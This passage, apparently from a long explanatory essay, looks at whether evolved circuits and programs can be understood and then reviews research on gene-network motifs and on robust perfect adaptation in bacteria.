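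The simulation also showed many transients, brief signals that appear before the gates settle. Thompson suggested that evolution had found a kind of digital design that human designers don't use. So the circuit's physics was no longer mysterious, but an engineer might still find its organisation strange.

The experiment both varied the test conditions and added a steady clock, so either change, or both, could explain this. A steady clock gives a circuit a ready-made measure of time, so the circuit doesn't need the kind of timer that the earlier analysis could not explain. An experiment with the clock but only one chip would help to separate the two effects.

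Adrian Stoica and colleagues evolved transistor circuits that worked on the chip but sometimes failed in simulation, so they tested some members of each generation on the chip and others in the simulator. This favours circuits whose behaviour the simulator can reproduce. They also proposed rewarding circuits that behave differently on the chip and in the simulator, to find effects that the simulator leaves out.

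### Standard components, unfamiliar connections

A circuit that evolves entirely in simulation can use only the physics that programmers put into the simulator. Layzell considered such circuits easy to analyse for this reason, and because the software can display the signal at any point.

One of his examples is a slow oscillator that Thompson had evolved in a simulation of 100 logic gates. Each gate took about a nanosecond to respond, yet the output repeated only every quarter of a millisecond, 250,000 times more slowly. The circuit produced two fast oscillations at nearly the same frequency, which drifted in and out of step at a rate equal to the difference between them,

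f_beat = |f₁ − f₂|.

Oscillations at 100 and 100.004 megahertz, for example, would give a beat of 4 kilohertz. Gordon and Bentley add that an algorithm for dividing networks found no significant structural modules in this circuit. The circuit's operating principle was therefore clear even though its layout was not.

The best-known circuits evolved in simulation are John Koza's. He used genetic programming, a genetic algorithm that breeds programs. Each program was a tree of instructions that turned a very simple starting circuit into a larger one by adding standard components such as resistors and capacitors. The electronics simulator SPICE then scored the result. In one case, the search produced the ladder-shaped filter that George Campbell of AT&T patented in 1917. Coils in the signal's path hold back high frequencies, and capacitors between the path and ground divert them to ground.

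The NASA researcher Jason Lohn notes in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that several algorithms, not just Koza's, have produced designs that inventors had already patented.

These rediscoveries show that evolution can produce understandable designs. But they are poor evidence that standard components make a design understandable, because an engineer who recognises a patented circuit already has the inventor's explanation of it. A better test is a circuit that nobody had designed before.

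Koza's crossover filter is a better candidate. A crossover filter sends low notes to a loudspeaker's large cone and high notes to its small one. Engineers usually build it as two filters, each designed separately. Koza's version has many connections between the two halves. Because the search was restricted to components that standard theory covers, an engineer can calculate what the whole circuit does at any frequency. But the restriction did not produce separate modules, so an engineer cannot change the high-note half without checking the effect on the other.

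Restricting the search to simulation also had practical drawbacks. Gordon and Bentley report that Koza's group could not build many of its circuits, because the simulator allowed things that real components do not, such as extremely high currents. The simulation also assumed a temperature of exactly 27°C, so selection did not favor circuits that worked at other temperatures.

### Adders and multipliers

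Julian Miller and colleagues restricted the search much further. Their circuits consisted only of logic gates and multiplexers, with no loops, and a program evaluated them as pure logic, so timing and voltage could not affect the score. The group hoped to learn new design principles as well as produce working circuits. To find these principles, they evolved the same kind of circuit at several sizes and looked for what the versions had in common.

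Miller's group began with circuits that add binary numbers. By comparing many evolved one-bit and two-bit adders, they deduced the principle of the ripple adder, which adds column by column from right to left and passes a carry from each column to the next, as people do on paper. Nobody had built this principle into the search. But engineers already knew it, so the group knew what to look for, and an unfamiliar principle might have been much harder to spot.

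They then evolved circuits that multiply two-bit and three-bit numbers and were much more compact than conventional designs. These were a harder test of understanding, because an engineer can follow every gate in such a circuit and still not know why it needs so few. The group used data mining (automated pattern-finding) to look for common principles in the multipliers, but Gordon and Bentley report no new principle from it.

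These circuits are, however, more transparent than anything else in this record in one respect, because they can be tested on every possible input. A three-bit multiplier has six input bits, and so only 64 possible inputs. A computer can try them all and prove that the circuit is correct, even if nobody understands how it works. This quickly becomes infeasible as input bits are added. A circuit with 80 input bits has 2^80 possible inputs, which would take about 38 billion years to test at a million per second.

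Testing only some of the inputs did not work as a substitute for testing them all. When Miller and Peter Thomson scored three-bit multipliers on part of the table of correct answers, evolution never found one that worked on the rest. Drawing a new random part of the table for each generation did not help either. They had more success with circuits for square roots, where some of the missing cases affected only the least important digits and an approximate answer was acceptable.

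### Radio chips and evolved programs

In a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, Karahan and colleagues designed parts of high-frequency wireless chips by computer. Engineers usually choose the shapes of the metal structures on these chips from regular templates, but the Princeton method allows almost any shape. A neural network quickly predicts how a candidate shape will affect radio waves, and a search uses these predictions to find a shape with the required properties in minutes.

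The results look like random patches of metal, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. This is true of the layout, but the physics is known, unlike that of Thompson's timer. The equations of electromagnetism apply to strange shapes as well as regular ones, and engineers can simulate the fields around them. But engineers lack a short explanation of what each patch contributes, or of why one pattern works better than a slightly different one. The patches may not have simple, separate roles, because they influence one another through those fields.

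Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, evolves computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for the next round. One result was a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The company says the rule recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind chose the rule over a neural network trained for the same purpose because it performed better and was easier to interpret and debug.

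AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's classic method takes 49. A reader can follow the formulas line by line and check them with ordinary algebra without learning why 48 multiplications are enough.

Using a programming language does not guarantee that an evolved program will be readable, since people also write code that nobody can follow. The scheduling rule is readable partly because it is short. A long evolved program with many interacting special cases could be as hard to understand as Koza's crossover filter.

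### Which restrictions helped, and what they cost

Restrictions helped most clearly when they guaranteed that an existing description would cover everything the design could do. Researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory did this by forbidding feedback in their evolved logic circuits. Without loops, the final output could not depend on the exact speed of the gates, so a circuit that worked in a logic simulator also worked on the chip, apart from a short delay. Miller's circuits and AlphaEvolve's programs have the same guarantee. Koza's use of standard components provided it only within the simulator, and Whitley's limits on each cell did not provide it because they left timing unrestricted.

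None of these restrictions selects for layouts that divide into parts. The simulated slow oscillator, the crossover filter and the Princeton chips all rest on known physics or logic, yet their layouts are hard to divide. Evolution therefore still makes circuits hard to understand when the physics is known, but the difficulty is milder because an analyst can work with a complete and accurate model.

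It is harder to judge how much restrictions reduce performance, because none of these experiments evolved circuits for the same task with and without a single restriction and compared the results. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) proposed that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that some of the circuits they miss may be better. Bird and Layzell warned that constraints make circuits more transparent but give up any advantage that unconventional designs offer. The evolved radio receiver is a clear example, since a search limited to ordinary oscillator parts would not have produced it. Gordon and Bentley note that digital circuits tend to need more components than analogue ones for the same computation. But Thompson only estimated how many more cells a human-designed tone detector would need, and he never built one.

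Miller's multipliers and Google's scheduling rule are evidence against a general trade-off between understandability and performance. Both came from searches confined to a language that people can read, and both beat the alternatives their makers compared them with. The drawback for Miller was that even a three-bit multiplier was hard to evolve. The Electrotechnical Laboratory tried to make larger problems manageable by letting evolution combine larger ready-made functions instead of single gates. Thompson objected that with such large pieces a small mutation can change the whole behaviour, which leaves selection few gradual improvements to build on. Using larger functions also rules out any better design that would require changes inside them.

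## Do gene networks reuse a small set of wiring patterns?

Researchers had to analyse each evolved circuit separately because nobody had a list of parts that such circuits tend to share. In 2002 Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute argued that such a list exists for living cells. The group found a few small wiring patterns that recur in many unrelated systems in the bacterium *E. coli*. If a pattern does the same job wherever it appears, understanding one example helps a biologist understand the others.

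### How a cell switches genes on and off

A gene is a stretch of DNA that specifies a protein. The cell first copies the gene into a short-lived molecule called messenger RNA, a step known as transcription, and then builds the protein from that copy. Bacteria often copy neighbouring genes into a single messenger RNA, and such a group of genes is called an operon.

E. coli has about 4,500 proteins but doesn't need all of them at once. The proteins that digest lactose, for example, are useful only when lactose is plentiful and glucose, a better food, is scarce. Proteins called transcription factors control which proteins the cell makes. They attach to the promoter, the region of DNA at the start of an operon, and change the rate of transcription. Activators raise the rate and repressors lower it. Many respond to a particular condition, such as a shortage of glucose or damage to the DNA. E.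 coli has about 300 transcription factors, according to Wentworth's *Book Review*.

Transcription factors are proteins too, so other transcription factors can regulate their genes. Biologists map this regulation as a gene regulatory network, with an arrow from each transcription factor's operon to every operon that factor regulates. The network shows only the slow part of the cell's control system, which takes minutes to act, and omits the direct interactions in which proteins switch one another on and off, often in less than a second.

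### Forty loops where chance would give two

In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) built such a map from an existing database and a literature search. It had 424 operons and 577 arrows, of which 58 led from an operon back to itself and 519 connected different operons.

To see whether a pattern is unusually common, one needs to know how often it would occur by chance. Suppose someone scatters E = 519 arrows among N = 424 operons, choosing both ends of each arrow at random. An arrow ends where it began with probability 1/N, so the expected number of self-regulating operons is

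E/N = 519/424 ≈ 1.2.

Alon's textbook counts 40. The 2002 paper's figure of 58 is higher, but either number is more than 30 times what chance would give.

The other famous pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Y, and X and Y both regulate Z. There are about N³ ways to choose X, Y and Z, and each of the three arrows is present with probability E/N². The expected number of loops is therefore

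N³ × (E/N²)³ = (E/N)³,

which is about 1.7 if E/N is first rounded to 1.2, and 1.8 if it isn't. The textbook counts 42.

This comparison exaggerates the excess, however, because a few transcription factors in the real network regulate a great many operons, and such hubs produce extra triangles even if everything else is random. Alon's group therefore also used a stricter comparison. A program takes two arrows, A→B and C→D, and swaps their ends to get A→D and C→B. After many swaps, every operon still has as many arrows in and out as before, but the rest of the wiring is random. *Network Motifs* (Milo et al., 2002) reports an average of 7 feed-forward loops per network in 1,000 networks made this way, with a standard deviation of 3, against 40 in the real network. The real network has about 6 times as many loops as these networks, down from about 25 times in the first comparison, but the difference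 is still far too large to be due to chance.

Under the stricter comparison, however, the scarcity of feedback loops in bacterial networks needs no special explanation. *Book Review* repeats Alon's observation that these networks have almost none, apart from self-regulation, whereas random networks commonly have them. The 2002 map has none at all, but Shen-Orr and colleagues found none in more than 80% of their randomised networks either.

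There are 13 ways to connect three operons, and Milo et al. found that only the feed-forward loop was significantly over-represented in E. coli. Of the 199 ways to connect four, only the bi-fan (two transcription factors that both regulate the same two operons) was over-represented. They named such patterns network motifs. Yeast, which is very distantly related to E. coli, has the same two motifs. Some logic chips designed by people also have them, including one with 612 feed-forward loops where about 3 would be expected. The feed-forward loop is not a motif in food webs (maps of which species eat which), so it is not a motif of every network.

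### Why a gene might repress itself

We can't tell what a pattern does from how often it appears, so Alon's group wrote equations for individual motifs and tested the predictions in living bacteria.

Let x be the concentration of a protein, b the rate at which the cell produces it, and a the fraction removed per minute. Most bacterial proteins are stable, so removal is mainly dilution as the cell grows and divides. Without self-regulation,

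dx/dt = b − ax.

If x starts at zero, it follows (b/a)(1 − e^(−at)) and levels off at b/a. It reaches half of that level when e^(−at) = ½, which gives a response time of

t = ln 2 / a.

The time a protein takes to reach half its final level doesn't depend on the production rate b, so a stronger promoter gives more protein in the end but doesn't shorten that time. If a is 0.02 per minute, it is about 35 minutes.

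Now suppose the protein represses its own gene. In the simplest version, the gene runs at the full rate b until x reaches a threshold K, and then production stops until x drops below K again. The concentration therefore settles at K. Early on, little protein is lost, so x is roughly bt and reaches K/2 at

t = K / (2b).

If b = 5aK, this equals 1/(10a), or 5 minutes. Allowing for the protein lost along the way adds about 16 seconds.

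Without self-repression, a gene with the same strong promoter could also bring its protein to K/2 in 5 minutes, but the level would keep rising to 5K. Making the extra protein would use up the cell's resources, and the excess might be toxic. Self-repression combines the fast start of a strong promoter with the lower final level of a weak one. It does not help when the gene switches off, because the remaining protein still has to be diluted away.

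Rosenfeld, Elowitz and Alon (2002), in *Negative Autoregulation Speeds the Response Times of Transcription Networks*, tested this with two artificial gene circuits in E. coli. Both produced a green fluorescent protein, so the researchers could track its concentration by the cells' brightness. The first circuit had no self-regulation. In the second, they fused the fluorescent protein to a repressor called TetR, so that the fused protein repressed its own gene. The first circuit took one cell cycle (the time between divisions) to reach half its final brightness, and the second took about a fifth of a cycle.

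Their model assumed that repression grows gradually, with production falling as b/(1 + x/k), where k measures how tightly the repressor binds. For strong repression the response time becomes

t = ln(4/3) / (2a),

or 0.21 of a cell cycle, with no adjustable numbers left to fit. The match with experiment is therefore impressive. The experiment also had a built-in control. The bacteria grew with a chemical that disables TetR, and until TetR had used it up, the self-repressing circuit was as slow as the other one. That is good evidence that the feedback itself caused the speed-up.

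The experiment shows what self-repression can do, but not why it is so common. Over 40% of E. coli's known transcription factors repress their own genes. *Negative auto-regulation increases the input dynamic-range of the arabinose system* (Madar, Dekel and colleagues, 2011) lists two other possible benefits. Self-repression can reduce random fluctuations in the amount of protein, and it can widen the range of signal strengths to which other genes respond. A biologist who finds a self-repressing gene still has to work out which of these benefits matters for that gene.

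### A loop that ignores brief signals

Each of the three arrows in a feed-forward loop can activate or repress, so there are eight types. A loop is coherent if X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its effect through Y, and incoherent otherwise. In the 2002 map, 34 of the 40 loops were coherent. According to *Book Review*, two of the eight types make up 80% of the total.

In the commonest type, all three arrows activate. Suppose that Z's promoter works as an AND gate, so that the cell makes Z only if X is active and there is enough Y. When a signal arrives, X becomes active almost at once, and Y starts to build up towards its maximum, Y_max. Production of Z begins only when Y passes a threshold T, after a delay of

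t_delay = (1/a) × ln[1 / (1 − T/Y_max)].

With a = 0.02 per minute again, the delay is 35 minutes if the threshold is half of Y_max, and 11 minutes if it is a fifth. A signal that ends before the delay is over produces no Z. When a longer signal stops, X becomes inactive and production of Z stops immediately, however much Y is left.

A simple chain, in which X activates Y and Y activates Z, would also ignore brief signals, but it would stop more slowly because the cell would keep making Z until Y fell below the threshold. The direct link from X to Z removes this lag.

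Shen-Orr and colleagues had made this prediction from the wiring and the AND gate, using the genes for digesting the sugar arabinose as an example. In that system, X is Crp, a transcription factor that becomes active when glucose is scarce, and Y is AraC, which responds to arabinose. In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element* (2003), Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested the prediction in living cells. They abruptly raised or lowered cAMP, the molecule that activates Crp, and tracked the response with a fluorescent protein. The genes came on late and went off without delay, as predicted. The delay was about 20 minutes, roughly as long as the accidental pulses of cAMP that occur when the bacteria move from one food supply to another.

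In the second common type, X activates Z but also activates Y, which represses Z. Production of Z therefore starts fast and slows once Y has built up, much as with self-repression. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues found this speed-up in E. coli's genes for digesting galactose (*The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, 2006). The loop can speed up the response of any gene, whereas self-repression can do so only for a transcription factor or genes that share its operon.

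These results explain how evolved parts work, and they go further than Thompson and Layzell could in explaining the tone detector's timer. The researchers used a few measurable quantities to predict how a living system would behave over time, and the predictions were correct. But a few successes don't show that the whole network consists of such parts, and much of the case for that depends on the pattern counts.

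### Is the random network the right comparison?

A pattern can be more common than chance would predict because selection favoured it, or because the chance model left out something else about how the network formed. In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup et al. (2004) demonstrated the second possibility by randomly linking 900 points on a square grid, with nearby points more likely to connect. No rule favoured any pattern, yet the swapping test detected three motifs, including the feed-forward loop and the bi-fan. Alon's group had found the same three in the nervous system of a tiny worm, where nearby cells are also more likely to connect.

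This is a serious problem for the worm result, but a much smaller one for E. coli. The critics say that a distance-based model would not suit transcription networks. Clustering alone is also unlikely to produce the E. coli pattern. If three operons form a triangle and each arrow points at random, six of the eight possible arrangements are feed-forward loops and the other two are cycles. E. coli's feed-forward loops occur in 22 separate systems, and the 2002 map has no cycles. If each system were an independent triangle with random arrows, the chance that all 22 would be feed-forward loops is about 1 in 560.

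Artzy-Randrup et al. gave another example that is harder to dismiss. They grew networks by adding points one at a time and linking each new point preferentially to those that already had many links. Feed-forward loops were always over-represented when all arrows ran from older points to newer ones, but under-represented when the arrows ran in random directions. So the way a network grows can produce an excess of feed-forward loops and no cycles, even if no selection acts on the loops.

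A later reanalysis deals with part of the problem. The swapping test examines one pattern at a time, although patterns overlap and affect one another's counts. Stivala and Lomi (2020), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, instead fitted a single model to the whole E. coli network. It makes the probability of a network proportional to

exp(θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + …),

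where each z measures how much of some pattern the network contains. A positive θ means that the pattern is more common than the other patterns in the model would make it. For the feed-forward loop, θ was 2.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 5.0. Self-regulation was also over-represented.

The intervals are wide, but hubs and the other patterns in the model evidently do not fully explain the excess. The way the network grew, which the model does not include, could still explain it. Stivala and Lomi treat functional and evolutionary significance as a separate question.

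### By-products of duplication and mutation

Genes often duplicate by accident, and a copied gene starts out with the same connections as the original. Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde argued in 2006 that such copying, together with rewiring, can fill a network with motifs that selection never favoured. Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that mutation, recombination and random drift can readily produce many features of known transcription networks. He added that nobody had formally demonstrated an adaptive origin for any of these networks.

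Gene duplication could produce a feed-forward loop. Suppose X represses its own gene and also regulates Z, and a duplication creates a second copy of X, called Y. X can repress Y's gene, because that gene has the same binding site, and Y regulates Z just as X does. If a mutation then stops Y from affecting X, the three form a feed-forward loop.

Duplicating a self-repressing gene would produce an incoherent loop. One copy, X, represses the other, Y, and both have the same effect on Z, so X's effect through Y is the opposite of its direct effect. About 70% of the self-regulating arrows in the 2002 map are repressive, so duplication should produce mostly incoherent loops. However, 85% of the real loops are coherent, compared with about 64% in the randomised networks. Later mutations could reverse some of the signs, but duplication in this simple form does not explain most of the loops that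 exist today.

Related genes in different species often belong to feed-forward loops whose transcription factors are unrelated. Those loops probably arose separately, so the copying of whole loops is a poor explanation for why the pattern recurs.

Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, partly support both sides. In their neutral model, which has no selection for motifs, transcription factors that control many operons often end up controlling the same ones. This overlap alone produces large numbers of feed-forward loops and bi-fans. Even by this conservative standard, a substantial group of the real structures looks adaptive.

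The by-product argument does not undermine the arabinose experiment, because that loop delays its genes whatever its origin. It does mean that researchers cannot assume a common pattern is a functional part. Counting patterns can help them choose which ones to study, but they need experiments to establish a function.

### What larger maps changed

The 2002 map included 116 transcription factors, well under half of E. coli's estimated total. Shen-Orr and colleagues still expected their results to hold, because randomly removing or rearranging a quarter of the connections left the motifs highly significant.

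Other studies have confirmed the excess of feed-forward loops reported in 2002. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues counted 138 of these loops in a larger map. *Patterns of subnet usage reveal distinct scales of regulation* (2010) puts the excess in the full network at 10.5 standard deviations, close to the 2002 figure of 10. *Differential enrichment of regulatory motifs in the composite network*, which used a database with 184 transcription factors, reports a significant excess under every growth condition examined.

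The original network lacked longer feedback loops, but *Information content based model for the topological properties* (2009) describes newer data in which some pairs of operons regulate each other. The original network looked so orderly partly because researchers had not yet found all the regulatory links.

### The same wiring can do different things

The predicted delay in the arabinose system depended on the AND gate, which the wiring diagram does not show. With an OR gate, either X or Y is enough to switch Z on. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter of the biocircuits online course, explains that the loop then responds at once when a signal arrives but keeps going for a while after the signal stops. The E. coli genes that build flagella, the rotating tails it swims with, behave this way. They start without delay and continue for about an hour after the signal ends. When researchers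 disabled the gene for Y, the flagella genes shut off as soon as the signal ended. The flagella system therefore behaves in the opposite way to the arabinose system, even though the two have the same wiring.

Ingram and colleagues (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, extended this objection to the bi-fan. They simulated five versions of it with a wide range of realistic reaction rates and found no characteristic behaviour; some versions responded in opposite ways to the same input. Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner (2015) examined nearly 17 million simulated three-gene circuits, in which each gene was either on or off. A single wiring pattern could produce from twelve to almost thirty thousand different patterns of gene activity.

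Sebastian Ahnert and Thomas Fink replied in 2016 that this defines "function" too narrowly. They found that wiring does predict broader properties, such as how varied a circuit's repeating cycles can be. But biologists usually want to know what a particular circuit does, and the broader properties don't help much with that. A better reply is that the information missing from the wiring can be quite limited. For the coherent feed-forward loop, the type of gate determines whether the delay comes at the start or the end, and the threshold and removal rate determine its length. For the bi-fan, however, no similarly short list of measurements is known to determine its behaviour.

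A motif's neighbours can also change what it does. In E. coli, the middle gene of a feed-forward loop, Y, often regulates itself. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* (Singh, Bhattacharya and Raman, 2026) reviews simulations of this combination. An incoherent loop normally produces a brief pulse of the output gene, Z. When Y regulated itself, the loop still produced a pulse if the input started high, but if the input started low, Z rose late and stayed high. Neither motif does this by itself, so a biologist who had studied them separately would have predicted the wrong response.

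Some combinations of wiring patterns are easier to understand. When the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* starves, it turns into a tough spore, and hundreds of genes switch on in successive waves. Several linked feed-forward loops control the waves. Some delay the next group of genes and others limit a group to a pulse of activity, so biologists can explain the whole sequence from what each loop does alone.

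The loops also cover only part of the network. In the 2002 map, feed-forward loops control 40 of the 424 operons. Others belong to a simpler pattern, in which one transcription factor alone controls a set of operons. But more than 70% of the operons connect to six dense regions where many transcription factors jointly regulate many operons. Shen-Orr and colleagues identified these regions with a clustering program and suggested that they may be the core of the network's computation. The operons in each region share a broad biological role, such as responding to stress. The wiring diagram does not show how each promoter combines its inputs, so researchers would have to measure this to learn what a region computes.

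## Does the need for robustness leave only a few workable designs?

Pattern counts alone cannot show that selection favoured the feed-forward loop. *Book Review* takes a second argument, not based on counts, from Alon's textbook. A cell has to keep working while the numbers of its molecules fluctuate. If only a few designs can do a job under those conditions, evolution must end up with one of them, however haphazard its search. Biologists could then work out the possible designs and check which one a cell uses. Wentworth concludes that robustness "forces the use of a handful of understandable structures".

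The best-studied example is exact adaptation, in which a system responds to a change in its input and then returns to its original output, even if the input stays at the new level. Our eyes do something similar when we walk out of a dim room into sunlight.

### A controller that corrects its own error

Let u be the input, y the output, and x an internal quantity that pushes y down:

dy/dt = u − x − y

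dx/dt = k(y − 1)

where k is any positive number. Suppose u has been 2 for a long time. x stops changing only when y = 1, and y stops changing only when x + y = u, so the system rests at x = 1 and y = 1. Now u jumps to 5. The output rises, which makes x grow, and the growing x pushes the output back down. The system comes to rest again only when y is back at 1, this time with x at 4.

The value of k doesn't change where the system settles, only how it gets there. A larger k makes x respond faster, and if k is above ¼, y swings below 1 and back before it settles.

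Engineers call this integral feedback, because x adds up the error y − 1 over time. Proportional feedback can't return y to the same value after u changes. If x were always 9y, for example, y would settle at u/10, and the jump in u from 2 to 5 would move y permanently from 0.2 to 0.5.

Integral feedback requires that the rate at which x changes not depend on x itself. If x also decayed at a rate of 0.1x, then with k = 1 the output y would settle at about 1.09 before the jump and 1.36 after it. If x is a concentration, it can't be negative, so the system cannot bring y back to 1 when u is below 1.

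### How bacteria adapt

*E. coli* looks for food by swimming straight for about a second, tumbling for a tenth of a second, then setting off in a random new direction. Because it is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, it compares the current concentration with the recent past and tumbles less often when conditions are improving. For this to work at different background concentrations, the tumbling frequency has to return to normal after each change. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, it does so over more than five orders of magnitude of food concentration.

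Active receptors make the cell tumble, and an attractant (a chemical that the cell swims towards) makes receptors less active. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, that make receptors more active again. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed that CheR always works at full speed and that CheB acts only on active receptors. If M is the amount of tagged receptor and A is the total activity, then in the simplest version

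dM/dt = V_R − V_B × A / (K + A),

where V_R and V_B are the two enzymes' top speeds and K is the activity at which CheB runs at half speed. M stops changing only when

A = K × V_R / (V_B − V_R).

The attractant's concentration does not appear in this formula, so the activity always returns to the same level. M corresponds to x in the example above. If CheB also removed tags from inactive receptors, the final activity would depend on the attractant, and the cell would need precisely the right enzyme levels to adapt exactly.

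Barkai and Leibler simulated a fuller version of the model and randomly doubled or halved all of its parameters. More than 80% of the altered versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Their adaptation times varied much more. The steady activity is not robust either, since the formula for A contains the enzymes' speeds.

The model therefore predicts that changing a cell's enzyme levels will alter how often it tumbles and how long it takes to adapt, but not the precision of its adaptation. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this in living bacteria. They used a chemical to control how much CheR the cells made, then watched the cells tumble before and after adding attractant. The results matched the model's predictions of both what would change and what would stay the same, which is strong evidence for the mechanism.

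In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that Barkai and Leibler's mechanism is a form of integral feedback. They also argued that any robust mechanism for perfect adaptation needs integral control in some form. Their argument therefore rules out alternatives as well as explaining one mechanism.

Real bacteria don't adapt perfectly, though. In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found that adaptation becomes less precise as the attractant concentration rises. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* describes the attractant serine as a well-known exception to precise adaptation. If a cell needs only approximate adaptation, a proof about perfect adaptation doesn't rule out other designs, such as strong proportional feedback.

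### Every network of three enzymes

A computer search can allow for some error. *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation* (Ma, Trusina and colleagues, 2009) covers every possible network of three enzymes, in which one receives the input, one gives the output and the third can play any role. Each of the nine possible links, including those from an enzyme to itself, can activate, inhibit or be absent. That gives 3⁹ = 19,683 networks, of which 16,038 have a path from input to output.

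Ma and colleagues simulated each of these networks with 10,000 random sets of reaction rates, about 160 million circuits in all. In most of the simulations, they raised the input by 20%. A circuit passed if its output first changed by more than 20% and then settled within 2% of its original level. About 0.01% of the circuits passed. They called a network robust if it passed with more than 10 of its 10,000 sets of rates, and 395 networks (2.5%) did.

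All 395 contained at least one of two patterns. One is negative feedback through a "buffer" enzyme, which integrates the error as x does. The other is an incoherent feed-forward loop in which the third enzyme is a "proportioner": its activity is proportional to the input's effect, so it can cancel that effect at the output. A simple version is

dy/dt = u/x − y, with x = cu.

Here y settles at 1/c for any input, and c doesn't need a special value.

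An adapting network needs a buffer or a proportioner, not just feedback of some kind, and this requirement accounts for most of the narrowing. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) states as a general principle that an adapting system needs negative feedback, an incoherent feed-forward loop or both. That principle alone would rule out fewer than a third of the 16,038 networks, because 11,070 of them contain negative feedback.

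*Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection* (Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler, 2009) points out that the search covered less than 4% of the possible range of reaction rates. But other methods have given the same answer. Paul François and Eric Siggia simulated the evolution of random gene networks, scored them for adaptation, and got the same two kinds of network. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* replaced the enzymes with genes that regulate one another and also found two classes.

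The search was less helpful for predicting which of the two designs cells would use. Incoherent feed-forward loops consistently did better in the simulations, yet Ma and colleagues knew of no clear case of a living system using one to adapt well. *E. coli*'s system uses the feedback design. Ma and colleagues suggested that real enzymes often respond too steeply to their inputs for the feed-forward loop's proportioner to work. Their main simulations left out such steep responses.

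Eldar and colleagues (2002) ran a similar search on the patterning of the fly embryo. Some cells release a signalling molecule that spreads to their neighbours, and each neighbour develops according to how much it receives. Suppose the concentration falls by a factor of e over each length λ. If the source doubles its output, every boundary between cell types moves outwards by λ × ln 2, or about 0.7λ, which could badly distort the body. According to *Book Review*, only a few tiny regions of the parameter range gave robust patterns, and they all used a similar mechanism.

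### Networks of any size

Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures*, point out that signalling systems in real cells can involve hundreds or thousands of kinds of molecule. No search can cover every network of that size, since even five enzymes can be linked in 3²⁵ ways, or about 847 billion.

Araujo and Liotta (2018) proved a theorem instead, in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*. They wrote the condition for perfect adaptation as a sum that must equal zero. Each term combines one route from input to output with the feedback loops and self-regulation elsewhere in the network. A network of 10 nodes can have 362,880 terms. For adaptation to survive changes in the reaction rates, the terms must vanish in groups because of the network's structure, not because the rates happen to have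 the right values.

Araujo and Liotta proved that any network that robustly achieves perfect adaptation must be divisible into opposer modules, balancer modules, or both. In an opposer module, one or more nodes in a feedback loop integrate an error. Such a node has no effect on its own rate of change, so the terms that include this effect are zero. In a balancer module, the signal splits into two or more parallel routes whose effects cancel where they meet again. Every route from the network's input to its output must be either opposed or balanced.

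The three-enzyme search had therefore found both basic mechanisms, but not all the ways to use them. For example, several nodes can perform integration together. A network that combines an opposer with a balancer needs at least five nodes, so Ma and colleagues could not have found one.

The theorem's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A network with the right modules must also be stable, and negative feedback can make it oscillate. The theorem covered networks of any size, but not every kind of chemistry. Araujo and Liotta (2023) extended their approach to all chemical reaction networks in *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, noting that earlier criteria had covered only a tiny subset of these. Adaptation still required a form of integral control, often with several integrals working together.

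So robustness leaves very few principles but an unlimited number of designs, some of which are hard to recognise. Lin, Antoneli and Wang (2026), in *Automated Classification of Homeostasis Structure in Input-Output Networks*, studied a looser condition than perfect adaptation. They required only that, at some input level, a slight change in the input have no effect on the settled output, so the output stays nearly constant around that level. The theory again gives two types of mechanism, which generalise feedback and feed-forward loops. This partly answers the objection that real adaptation is imperfect, although an output can be roughly constant without meeting even this condition.

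Finding the mechanisms by hand becomes intractable as a network grows, so Lin and colleagues wrote a program that lists them from the wiring diagram alone. A biologist would still need to find out which of these mechanisms a cell uses. In one of Araujo and Liotta's examples, the same 12-node network can adapt in two ways, depending on the reaction kinetics at a few of its nodes.

### Steps that look wasteful

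Knowing what a system must withstand can also explain parts that seem pointless. A ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, must pick the right building block from many similar ones. The right block binds more tightly and so stays longer, but at equilibrium perhaps 1% of the bound blocks would be wrong. Before adding a block to the protein, the ribosome uses energy on a side reaction and then waits, which gives wrong blocks another chance to fall off. If the block falls off, the ribosome has to start again.

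This is called kinetic proofreading, and it works because of the delay. Suppose wrong blocks fall off at a rate of 10 per second and right ones at 0.1 per second. After 0.3 seconds, about 97% of the right blocks remain but only 5% of the wrong ones, so the error rate drops from 1% to about 0.05%. The energy makes the step irreversible. Without that energy, the reactions would settle back to equilibrium and the error rate would return to 1%.

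Some receptors seem even more wasteful, because they both activate and deactivate the same signalling molecule inside the cell. Let R be the number of receptors and s the active fraction of the molecule. If the receptors activate it at a rate aR(1 − s) and deactivate it at a rate bRs, the two rates balance when

s = a / (a + b).

R has cancelled out, so a cell with 20% more receptors than usual reaches the same signal level, but sooner. The outside signal still affects this level because a and b depend on the fraction of receptors bound to it.

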